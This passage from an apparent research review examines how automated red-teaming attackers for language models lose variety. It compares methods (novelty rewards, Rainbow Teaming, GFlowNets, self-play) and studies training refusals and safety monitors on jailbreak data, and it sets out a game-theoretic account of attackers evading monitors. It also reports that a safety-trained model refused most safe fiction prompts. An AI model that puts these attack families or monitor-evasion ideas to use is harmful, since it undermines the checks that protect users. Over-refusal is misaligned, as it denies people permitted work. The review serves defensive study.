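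By the end of training, this average distance had fallen by 37 to 39 percent, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from 4 percent or less to between 58 and 85 percent. In two of the runs, the attacks first became more varied, by as much as 66 percent, before narrowing. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which may make the decline look more certain than it is.

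The mix of attack families changed as well. In the first three updates, 53 percent of successful attacks asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a list or a translation, and 14 percent presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the last three, those shares were 16 and 63 percent. Some of this shift may have happened because the defender was also learning to refuse attacks that had worked.

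### Rewards for novelty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) adds two kinds of term to the attacker's objective: an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being less predictable, and novelty rewards, which favour attacks that differ from everything it has written so far in training. One novelty reward compares word sequences and the other compares embeddings.

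Novelty rewards work against narrowing by making a strategy less valuable the more the attacker uses it. In the example above, if overuse reduced the best strategy's total reward from 0.9 to 0.8, the two best strategies would each make up about half the attacks, even with β = 0.02.

The attacker was GPT-2, a very small language model. When its task was to get another model to continue film reviews with toxic text, novelty rewards made its attacks much more varied than ordinary training did, and about as successful. Against two models trained to follow instructions, novelty rewards also made the attacks more successful, probably because the attacker explored more widely. Simpler remedies were less effective. Raising β increased variety but reduced success, sampling more randomly gave a smaller gain in variety, and the entropy bonus had little effect by itself.

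Novelty rewards need careful tuning, because weighting novelty too heavily can make attacks less successful. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on.

Some of the successes may also have been mistakes by the classifier that judged the answers. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic answers from Llama 2, a chat model with extensive safety training. The paper's four examples are harmless questions that got odd or dismissive answers, and the classifier gave those answers a 51 to 94 percent chance of being toxic. An attacker that explores more widely can also find more of the classifier's errors.

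### Searching a grid of attack types

Another approach is to give each type of attack a separate slot, so that it doesn't compete with other types. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. This is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each type.

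At each step, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the target model answers it. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell. The search doesn't train any of the models. A strategy that works 90 percent of the time can replace one that works 70 percent of the time only if they share a cell.

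After 2,000 steps, about 92 percent of the prompts in the grid worked against a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. This search used a filter that rejected rewritten prompts too similar to the originals. Without the filter, 99 percent worked, but many cells held nearly the same prompt. Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.79 without the filter and 0.42 with it, so the filter increased variety but lowered the success rate by about seven points. However, *RainbowPlus* (2025) points out that keeping one prompt per cell restricts variety. The search also doesn't cover styles of attack that its designers left out of the grid.

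Samvelyan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of these prompts. The success rate of 300 prompts from other grids then fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, and the success rate of PAIR, a different attack method, fell from 14 percent to zero. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the resulting prompts worked, so retraining gave much less protection against attacks adapted to the new model. They didn't compare 1,200 varied prompts with a narrower training set, so the experiment can't show how much the variety helped.

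### Generated goals and repeated attempts

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, got variety partly from the attacker's instructions. A language model first generated thousands of specific goals, each with its own question for the judge, such as whether an answer explains how to commit a particular crime. The attacker then trained on all of these goals with the reward

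R = success × similarity to an example × novelty × brevity

The example states the goal plainly, so rewarding similarity to it keeps attacks on different goals distinct. In the multi-step version, the attacker writes five attacks in a row for each goal. Only the first is rewarded for similarity to the example, and each later attack earns more the less it resembles the closest earlier one. Because the reward terms are multiplied, an attacker can't make up for a failed attack by making it unusual. One variant removes the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, so that it rewards new tactics rather than new topics.

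The table gives results for attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs. Higher variety scores mean that attacks are farther apart.

| Attacker | Success (percent) | Overall variety | Variety of tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
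| Generated goals, several attempts | 86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, rewarding new tactics | 79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning removed nearly all the variety in the attacks. Generated goals restored some of it but lowered the success rate by seven points. Rewarding new tactics increased the variety of tactics further but lowered the success rate by another ten points. The curiosity method's success rate varied enormously between runs, so its average is not very informative.

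However, the attacks mostly did not meet their assigned goals. These success rates count any answer that a general moderation classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answer met the specific goal, success fell to 15 percent for the one-attempt method and 3 percent for the others that used generated goals. Half of the training reward for success came from the general classifier, which was easier to trigger.

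The method worked better on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or other material that an AI system reads. There, the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded 32 to 42 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without training, and their attacks were almost as varied overall as the untrained model's.

### Mixed results from other remedies

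In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker even more detailed instructions. Each instruction named a goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34 to 85 percent on goals used in training and from 21 to 29 percent on new ones. The trained attacker's successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so strength and variety don't always conflict.

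Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for differing from a fixed set of the untrained model's attacks. In one setup, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the training goals but more often on new ones, and its attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In the setup that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. They couldn't explain the collapse, but suggested that further tuning might prevent it. Because the comparison set is fixed, an attacker could also, in principle, earn the reward by repeating one attack unlike anything in the set.

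Developers can also vary the defenders, the models that the attacker is trained against. In early work on its attacker GPT-Red, OpenAI found that training against a single defender often led to a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the other eight. This result shows that the attacker adapted to its targets, but it does not show how many different strategies the attacker used.

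### Measuring variety

Most of these experiments measure variety as the average distance between embeddings, which can hide large differences in strategy. Tava's first and third runs ended with nearly the same distance, 64 and 62 percent of the starting value. But in the first run, 79 percent of successful attacks belonged to one family, while in the third, the four largest families made up 32, 30, 19 and 17 percent.

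The effective number of families distinguishes the two runs. It is exp(H), where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy and p is each family's share of the attacks. This is the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy. Tava's first run ended with about two effective families and the third with about four. In the three-strategy example, the effective number is 1.04 when β = 0.02 and 2.96 when β = 0.5.

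Counting families has problems too. Tava's program gave each attack only the closest of seven labels, even if the attack combined several techniques, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The count also depends on how broad the families are, since one label can cover several strategies that a monitor would have to learn separately.

Length can distort embedding distances. Longer attacks tended to be closer together in Tava's data even before training, and in two runs the average length roughly doubled. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the final measured loss of variety from 37–39 percent to 28–32 percent. Attackers can also exploit the measure when it is part of their reward. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text easily raised the variety score, which is why they also reward brevity. They described the curiosity-trained attacks as "fairly uniform to the human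 eye", even though these attacks had four times the overall variety score of attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Differences in topic can also inflate variety scores. Attacks on many different subjects can be far apart in an embedding even when they share a template, as some written by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did. The untrained attacker in the table had the highest variety score but almost never succeeded, so variety scores mean little without success rates.

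A more direct test would be to train the monitor on some of the attacks and see whether it catches the rest. If it catches nearly all of them, the attacks may be less varied than they look, at least for that monitor.

### The capability gap

A more capable model can write better attacks from instructions alone, without reinforcement learning that rewards repetition. The attackers Panfilov and colleagues tested worked this way.

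To predict success, they compared the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the capability gap is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the median curve across most of the targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

An attacker counts as succeeding on a request if any of up to 25 attempts with the best of the four methods works. On this curve, an attacker succeeds on about 31 percent of requests against an equally capable target. An attacker that scores 62 percent, about the level of the strongest in the study, would succeed on about 68 percent of requests against a target that scores 40 percent, but only about 9 percent against one that scores 80 percent.

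If this pattern continues, any fixed attacker will become less effective as its targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues expect this to happen to human red-teamers once models surpass them. But general ability doesn't fully explain attack success. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their scores, probably because of their safety training. Attack success was also more closely related to scores in social sciences such as psychology than to scores in science and mathematics, which may mean persuasion matters.

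The curve may not hold for attackers trained with reinforcement learning, which could be much stronger than their general ability suggests. It also describes only attackers' success, so it doesn't show whether more capable models use more strategies.

A varied set of attacks from weak models may therefore contain few that work against a strong target. The attacks that fail could still be useful for training a monitor, since Kaushik and colleagues found that failed attempts were valuable training data for question-answering models. Monitors are also often much smaller than the models they protect, so an attacker that is weak against the protected model could still be strong against its monitor.

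## Experiments that change only the attack data

Several studies from 2024 to 2026 come close to a fair test, in which two copies of a model differ only in the attacks they trained on. Most trained language models to refuse harmful requests. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier that screens prompts before the main model reads them, so its results are the most relevant to safety monitors.

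### Two sources of attacks, one training method

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. One copy learned from attacks that a reinforcement-learning attacker had discovered. The other learned from attacks made with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's answers. The training steps and tests were the same for both.

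The CHASE attacker is an open model with 14 billion parameters. It gets a harmful request and an instruction to rewrite it without changing its aim, but no examples of jailbreaks and no hints about how to get past a refusal. It writes eight versions of each request, and each version earns the reward

R = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2 × I

Here r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it answers. s and c are ratings from 0 to 1 of how specific and how convincing the answer is, and I is a rating of how well it fulfils the original request. Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker earns almost no reward for turning the request into a harmless one that the target will answer. A detailed harmful answer earns more than a vague one, whereas every success in Tava's experiment earned the same reward.

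Each defender trained in two stages. The first was reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 attacks that had already worked. The model received no reward for complying and a reward between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on how well it explained the refusal. After this stage, the CHASE-trained copy refused 48 percent of the attacks, up from none. In the second stage, the team sampled many answers to each attack, picked the best refusal and trained the model to imitate it. This stage also included refusals of plain harmful requests, along with helpful answers to harmless requests to keep the model from refusing everything.

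The tests used 200 harmful requests, half from the BeaverTails collection and half from JailbreakBench, with five families of attack, including PAIR. TAP rewrites requests much as PAIR does, but explores several branches at once. AutoDAN mutates prompts and keeps the ones that work, PAP uses persuasion, and the last family translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. An answer scores 0 if it is a refusal or useless and 1 if it is as specific and convincing as possible, so lower scores are better. The table gives average scores over the two collections.

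| Attack family | Before training | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on CHASE attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Average harm fell by 43.2 percent after training on CHASE attacks and by 28.6 percent after training on PAIR attacks. These averages make the PAIR-trained copy look better by comparison because it had seen one of the five test families in training. On the other four, harm fell by about 51 percent with CHASE training and 9 percent with PAIR training. Training on PAIR gave little protection even against TAP, a closely related attack.

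PAIR's attacks made a worse training set than the CHASE attacker's in this experiment, although PAIR was the stronger attacker by most measures. Before training, PAIR got an answer to about 90 percent of the requests, compared with about 51 percent for the CHASE attacker, and its average harm score was 0.67, compared with about 0.47. The CHASE attacker did better only on the quality of the answers it got, which were more specific and convincing.

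Markasserithodi and colleagues think the CHASE attacks worked better because an attacker without templates has to find general ways of reframing a request, which other methods also use. That would support using varied attacks, but they don't measure how varied either training set was or say how many PAIR attacks they used. A small or repetitive PAIR set could produce the same result. McFadden and colleagues' malware results are similarly hard to interpret because the wide-ranging attacker, REPLICANT, was also the stronger one.

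Some of the test requests may also not have been new, because one appendix lists JailbreakBench among the sources of the CHASE attacker's training requests. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since on BeaverTails alone, leaving out PAIR, the reductions were still about 47 and 8 percent.

### The cost in refusals

The CHASE-trained model answered all of 100 everyday harmless requests, though its training had included others from the same source. But it answered only 44.4 percent of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which look dangerous. In a separate test, *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused just 7.6 percent of these prompts.

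The CHASE-trained model answered 76 percent of safe questions about definitions and 68 percent of those about historical events, but only 8 percent of safe prompts about games and fiction. It seems to have learned to treat fictional framing as a sign of an attack. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a reasonable tradeoff, since most jailbreaks that people write use some kind of pretence. A monitor that learned the same association would wrongly flag many harmless requests from fiction writers.

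Training also lowered the model's score from 7.42 to 5.50 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning marked out of 10. Most of the loss was in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding held up fairly well.

The study reports refusals of safe prompts only for the CHASE-trained copy. If the PAIR-trained copy refused fewer safe prompts, some of the CHASE advantage may come from refusing more prompts overall rather than from recognizing harm better. Comparing two monitors at the same false-positive rate would rule this out.

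The extra protection was also uneven. Handwritten role-play templates still got past the CHASE-trained model 27.8 percent of the time, and translated requests from JailbreakBench did slightly more harm than before training. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and language models judged the answers. The judge that rated how well an answer fulfilled the request agreed closely with human raters on 100 examples (a correlation of 0.84), but those raters were three of the study's authors.

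### Plain requests as a baseline

A comparison of strong and varied attacks also needs a baseline that is neither, and undisguised harmful requests are the obvious choice. Obidov and colleagues included such a baseline. Their method keeps the language model's parameters fixed and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of its attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between words.

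The method needs very little data, so training sets were easy to swap. Each set had 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, which were all plain requests, all jailbreaks written by people, all products of GCG, or five of each. GCG is a program that uses a model's gradients to search for text that makes a harmful request succeed. The team trained five chat models on each set, then tested them on 235 new prompts from each of nine families.

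Six of the nine families were absent from every training set, but five of those six use gradients to search for text, as GCG does. Only PAIR works in a clearly different way. The table gives the average percentage of prompts that the five models rejected. The last column is the share of safe XSTest prompts they refused.

| Harmful training prompts | All nine families | Six held-out families | PAIR | Human-written | Safe prompts refused |
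| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.2 | 70.6 | 48.9 | 57.2 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4 | 96.4 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 of each kind | 96.6 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 88.7 | 10.1 |
| 15 GCG attacks | 97.2 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 93.7 | 11.4 |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 11.1 |

Training on plain requests worked almost exactly as well as training on the mixture, scoring 96.44 percent overall against 96.58. It did slightly better than the mixture on PAIR and almost six points better on human-written jailbreaks, even though the mixture contained some of those. The best training set contained only human-written jailbreaks, and it beat the mixture by nearly two points overall and by about six on PAIR.

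The order of the rows means little. When Obidov and colleagues retrained on the mixture with three random seeds, the average was 96.74 percent, so a gap of 0.14 points isn't meaningful. Most of the lead for human-written jailbreaks comes from two of the five models. With only 15 harmful prompts, the particular prompts may matter as much as the family they come from.

The more interesting result is how much training on plain harmful requests improved resistance to attacks. Before this training, the five models already rejected about 90 percent of such requests on average. Training them on more refusals of the same kind probably taught them little about what is harmful and mainly made their existing refusals easier to trigger. Many of the test attacks also leave the harmful request readable and attach odd text to it, so a model that reacts more strongly to the request will resist them.

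The test attacks may also have been fairly weak. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected 71 percent of PAIR prompts in this study but only about 10 percent in the CHASE experiment. The requests and judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that PAIR was much less effective here. Training on 15 plain requests already stopped nearly all the attacks, so a better training set could have improved the results only slightly.

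Attacks tuned to the defence were harder to stop. The models trained on plain requests rejected an average of about 82 percent of adaptive PAIR attacks, compared with 94 percent of PAIR attacks prepared in advance. For GCG, they rejected about 89 percent of adaptive attacks, compared with 96 percent of those prepared in advance. The team did not run this test on models trained on the other three sets, so training on real attacks might have helped more against adaptive attacks.

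The CHASE experiment gives a reason not to rely on plain requests alone. Both defenders trained on hundreds of them, but the PAIR-trained one was still weak against most other attack families.

### Models that have not yet learned to refuse

Training on plain requests helped far less in an experiment that started from a model with no safety training. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and grouped them into 5,688 clusters. A language model then combined two to seven tactics at a time to turn plain harmful requests into jailbreaks. The same process turned harmless requests into prompts that look like jailbreaks.

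The team started with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. They trained it on 300,000 ordinary instructions, with all refusals removed, and added various kinds of safety data. The full safety set had 50,000 examples each of plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. DAN, one of the tests, is a separate collection of jailbreak templates written by people.

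| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that succeed | New jailbreaks from the same method | DAN jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
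| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

After training only on plain requests, the model refused nearly all plain harmful requests, but more than half of the new jailbreaks still worked. Training only on jailbreaks had the opposite weakness, since about a fifth of plain harmful requests still succeeded. The model needed training on both kinds to resist both. The combined training set was twice as large as either half, but that can't explain why the model trained on each half failed on the kind of request that half left out.

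This result need not conflict with *AttentionSwitch*. The five chat models in that study could already refuse and only needed to refuse more readily, while Llama 2 had to learn everything from the new data. The same difference could matter for monitors. A probe on a safety-trained model may need few attacks because the model has already learned much about harm, while a small classifier trained from scratch may need both attacks and plain requests. The success of 15 plain prompts therefore may not generalize.

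The model trained on jailbreaks without harmless lookalikes stopped 99 percent of new jailbreaks made by the same method, but it refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes and let through 44.3 percent of the DAN jailbreaks. With the lookalikes added to the training data, only 16.0 percent of DAN jailbreaks got through. This is probably because a model trained on jailbreaks alone can rely on their style, which works until an attack comes in a different style.

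Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in their main test, where adding harmless lookalikes let more jailbreaks through. Their test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, so a model could do well by recognizing the style. *WildTeaming at Scale* also shows a small loss on that kind of test, from 1.0 to 2.5 percent. The benefit appeared only on attacks from other sources, and some of it may be due to the lookalikes doubling the amount of safety data.

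A comparison with older safety data also favors the varied set but is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 2 on a mixture of public safety datasets, one of which contained DAN jailbreaks. In the DAN test, 27.3 percent of attacks still succeeded against this copy, almost twice as many as after training on the varied set, which had not used that DAN collection. But the team says the public datasets also had poorer example answers, because their creators had meant them for ranking answers rather than for imitation.

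### A better writer or more variants

Developers who find a new jailbreak usually want to block similar attacks before anyone tries them. Peng and colleagues studied how many examples this takes. Their monitor was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, and it protected three chat models in turn. The training went as follows:

1. The team observes one or more successful attacks from each of six jailbreak strategies.
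2. A language model describes the strategy behind an attack and writes new attacks that use the same strategy for other harmful requests.
3. The monitor trains on the observed attacks, the new variants and harmless prompts from real users.
4. The team resets the threshold so that the system refuses as many prompts as it did before.

With one observed example of each strategy, the success rate of similar attacks fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of each strategy, such as those using a different code to disguise the request, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Even a modest change to a known strategy therefore weakened the protection, and none of the tests used an entirely new strategy.

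Two follow-up experiments come close to separating the effect of the attack-writing model's capability from the effect of attack variety. In one, Peng and colleagues varied the model that wrote the variants, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using variants from the most capable model reduced attack success by about 40 percent compared with using those from the least capable, though the improvement wasn't steady across models. The other methods they tried, including a simple classifier built on embeddings, barely improved when a more capable model wrote the variants.

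In the other experiment, they varied the number of variants for each strategy from zero to 1,000. When they had fewer than 1,000, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size. Average attack success fell from 12 percent with no variants to about 1.3 percent with 1,000. For the same amount of training, new examples were far more useful than repeated ones, and the number of different examples mattered more than the capability of the model that wrote them.

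This is some of the best evidence for variety, because the team trained a real monitor and kept its refusal rate roughly constant. But the variants applied the same six tricks to different requests, so the result concerns variety within a strategy and doesn't show that adding a seventh trick would help as much. The low refusal rate on harmless prompts may also be partly due to training and testing on prompts from the same collection.

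The experiment with different writers doesn't isolate the effect of capability either. Peng and colleagues measured capability with a test of general knowledge, not by how often the variants succeeded. They suggest that the results may also depend on how varied each writer's output was, how closely it resembled the test attacks, and how hard it was to get past the writer's own safety training. A more capable model could produce more varied output or match the test attacks more closely, and its safety training could be easier or harder to get past.

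### Attackers trained to cover more ground

Instead of adding a reward for novelty, an attacker can aim from the start to use each successful attack in proportion to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, did this with a GFlowNet, a training method that aims to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward. For a prompt x, the reward is roughly

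R(x) = p(x)^(1/β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

where p(x) is the chance that a classifier calls the target's answer toxic and π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model would write x. The second factor discourages gibberish, and β and γ control how strongly the attacker favours the highest values.

In the earlier example of three equally likely strategies, with p at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an attacker with β = 1 would use each about a third of the time. With β = 0.1, it would use them about 72, 22 and 6 percent of the time. A GFlowNet can therefore also narrow its attacks if the developer weights success too heavily. Lee and colleagues found it difficult to choose β and γ well.

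They solved this by adding a second stage of training. They saved every prompt from the first stage that was toxic enough and natural enough, then retrained the original attacker to imitate them all equally, whether they barely passed or scored best. This stage took less than 5 percent of the total training time.

They then trained a target model to refuse the resulting attacks. The model resisted attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods and was more robust than models trained on those methods' attacks. This fits the case for variety, but the attacks were both more varied and more effective than those from the other methods. The result shows that attacks with both qualities are good training data, but not which quality made the model more robust.

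Later work has made this kind of attacker more reliable. In its usual form, a GFlowNet has to estimate Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, and a poor estimate can make the attacker collapse onto a few prompts. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid this by comparing prompts in pairs. For prompts y₁ and y₂, the attacker minimizes

loss = [log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

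If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the loss is zero when the attacker is twice as likely to write the first prompt. Z cancels because it would appear in both probabilities. The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. It gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable text.

These changes raised the number of unique attacks from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92 percent. Kwon and colleagues also report that defences trained on the new attacks held up much better against other attackers than defences trained on attacks from rival methods. Like the earlier GFlowNet, the attacker outperformed its rivals in both success and variety.

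Jiang and colleagues compare two attack methods, PAIR and WildTeaming, that would suit a cleaner test. Against the model Vicuna-7B, PAIR found at least one working attack for 94.3 percent of harmful requests, and WildTeaming did so for 93.1 percent. They differed much more in finding several distinct attacks for the same request. Averaged over goals of one to five distinct attacks, the success rate within 30 tries was 88.1 percent for WildTeaming and 59.5 percent for PAIR. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the methods as sources of training data, but a developer could do so by training two copies of a monitor, each on the same number of successful attacks from a different method, and testing both on other families of attacks.

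### What else differed between the training sets

Training sets of equal size can still differ in both strength and variety, as Bartolo and colleagues' sets of questions did. The experiments in this section have similar limitations.

| Study | System trained | What changed | Test on unseen attacks | Other possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | One chat model | CHASE or PAIR attacks | Four families; harm fell 51 percent with CHASE, 9 with PAIR | Unknown size and variety of the PAIR set; possible difference in readiness to refuse |
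| Obidov and colleagues | Five chat models | Plain requests, one attack family or a mixture | Six families; 96 to 98 percent rejected with every set | Very small training sets; little room to improve; five of the six families closely related |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | One model without safety training | Plain requests, jailbreaks or both | DAN jailbreaks; 44, 16 and 14 percent succeeded | Different amounts of data |
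| Peng and colleagues, writer | Prompt classifier | Capability of the model writing variants | Known strategies, some altered; success fell about 40 percent | Possible differences in the variety and quality of the variants |
| Peng and colleagues, number | Prompt classifier | Number of different variants | Known strategies, some altered; success fell from 12 to 1.3 percent | No entirely new strategies in the test |
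| Lee and colleagues | Chat model | Attacks from a GFlowNet or other trained attackers | Other trained attackers; the GFlowNet set protected better | GFlowNet attacks also more effective |
| Kwon and colleagues | Language models | Attacks from an improved GFlowNet or rival methods | Other attackers; the improved GFlowNet set protected better | Improved GFlowNet attacks also more effective |

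## Training attacker and defender in rounds

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the defender learns to stop them. Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained their model after every round, so that the people writing attacks always faced the latest version. Language models can now write the attacks instead. The attacker learns to beat the current defender, the defender learns to resist the attacker, and the process repeats. When both learn at the same time, researchers call it self-play, a term from programs that mastered board games by playing against themselves. Each time the defender learns to stop the current attacks, the attacker has to find one that still works, so the attacks could become stronger and more varied. But the attacker can also reuse an old attack if the defender has forgotten how to stop it.

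### Attack and defence as a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Here the attacker's payoff is the share of attacks that get through, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that share. Suppose an attacker can use role-play or encoding, and a developer can tune a small monitor to catch one or the other at a fixed false-positive rate. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of attacks that get through.

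| Attack | Monitor tuned to role-play | Monitor tuned to encoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 10 | 70 |
| Encoding | 50 | 10 |

If the attacker always uses role-play, the developer can choose the monitor tuned to role-play, and only 10 percent of attacks get through. Always using encoding is no better, because the other monitor also holds it to 10 percent. An attacker who chooses at random, with role-play 40 percent of the time and encoding 60 percent, does much better. Against either monitor, 34 percent of the attacks get through:

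0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 10 = 34

No other mixture guarantees the attacker as much. The developer can also hold the attacker to 34 percent by sending a random 60 percent of inputs to the monitor tuned to role-play and the rest to the other monitor. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. When both sides use these mixtures, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

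The best attacker uses a mixture of attacks because each attack has a monitor that stops it most of the time. If encoding got past both monitors more often than role-play did, the attacker would always use encoding. With many possible attacks and defences, one attack is unlikely to beat all the others against every defence, so the best attacker usually needs several.

The attack with the highest success rate is not necessarily the one to use most. The best mixture uses encoding more than role-play, even though role-play succeeds up to 70 percent of the time and encoding at most 50 percent. A developer who collected only role-play attacks because they had the highest peak success rate, and tuned the monitor to them, would let half of the encoding attacks through.

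### How a defender forgets

Now suppose the developer retrains the monitor each round on only the latest attacks. The attacker starts with role-play, so the developer tunes the monitor to role-play. The attacker switches to encoding, and 50 percent of attacks get through. The developer then retrains the monitor on encoding, so the attacker returns to role-play and succeeds 70 percent of the time. This cycle can repeat forever, with the attacker succeeding 60 percent of the time on average, far above the 34 percent that a developer could guarantee by choosing at random.

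The developer may not notice, because after every round the monitor catches 90 percent of the attacks it has just trained on. A test on attacks from earlier rounds would reveal the problem.

Neural networks are prone to this kind of forgetting because training adjusts their parameters to suit the current examples without preserving what they learned from earlier ones. When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened malware detectors with new apps but no new attacks, the detectors lost some of their robustness in this way.

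### A population of opponents

The usual remedy is to train against many opponents, including earlier ones. A third option in the example would be a monitor that is trained on both kinds of attack and lets through 25 percent of each. A developer who trains only on the latest attacks would never choose this monitor, because a specialised one lets through only 10 percent of those attacks. The table compares the options when the training set keeps old attacks.

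| Training set | Tuned to role-play | Tuned to encoding | Trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play only | 10 | 70 | 25 |
| Encoding only | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Half of each | 30 | 40 | 25 |

The monitor trained on an equal mix of the two attacks has the lowest failure rate. Either attack then gets past it 25 percent of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by switching, and the cycle stops.

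The monitor trained on both encoding and role-play is the best choice only while role-play makes up between 25 and 62.5 percent of the training set. If the attacker keeps using encoding and the developer adds every new attack to the training set, role-play eventually falls below 25 percent. The monitor tuned to encoding then looks best again, and the attacker can return to role-play. Giving each attack family a fixed share of the training set prevents this, much as capping each family keeps mined examples varied.

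A single monitor may also be unable to handle both attacks well, as Tramèr and Boneh showed for some kinds of image attack. If the monitor trained on both let through 40 percent of each, the developer would do better to keep the two specialised monitors and choose between them at random.

Game theorists have studied this approach since 1951, when George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium under this rule. Her proof covers only the averages, so a player's latest strategy can still be poor. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks. Their method keeps a growing collection of trained players and trains each new one against a mixture of earlier opponents.

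Attackers can also train against a population of monitors. Suppose an attacker meets each of the two specialised monitors half the time. If it can't tell them apart and is rewarded only for success, it will end up always using role-play, because 40 percent of role-play attacks get through on average, compared with 30 percent of encoding attacks. An attacker that can try something, see the result and adjust will learn to use encoding against one monitor and role-play against the other, and 60 percent of its attacks will get through. Training against varied monitors therefore encourages varied attacks mainly when the attacker can adapt to each monitor.

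### From alternating rounds to self-play

The first systems of this kind for chatbots trained the attacker and the target in rounds. In MART, which Suyu Ge and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023, an attacker model wrote prompts, the target model trained on safe answers to the prompts that had worked, and the attacker trained on its own successes. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers on adversarial tests fell by up to 84.7 percent. Muxi Diao and colleagues' SEAS (2024) improved both models over three rounds in a similar way. In both systems, each model trained against an opponent that did not change until the next round.

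Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, removed the wait between turns. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both sides and learns from every batch of games:

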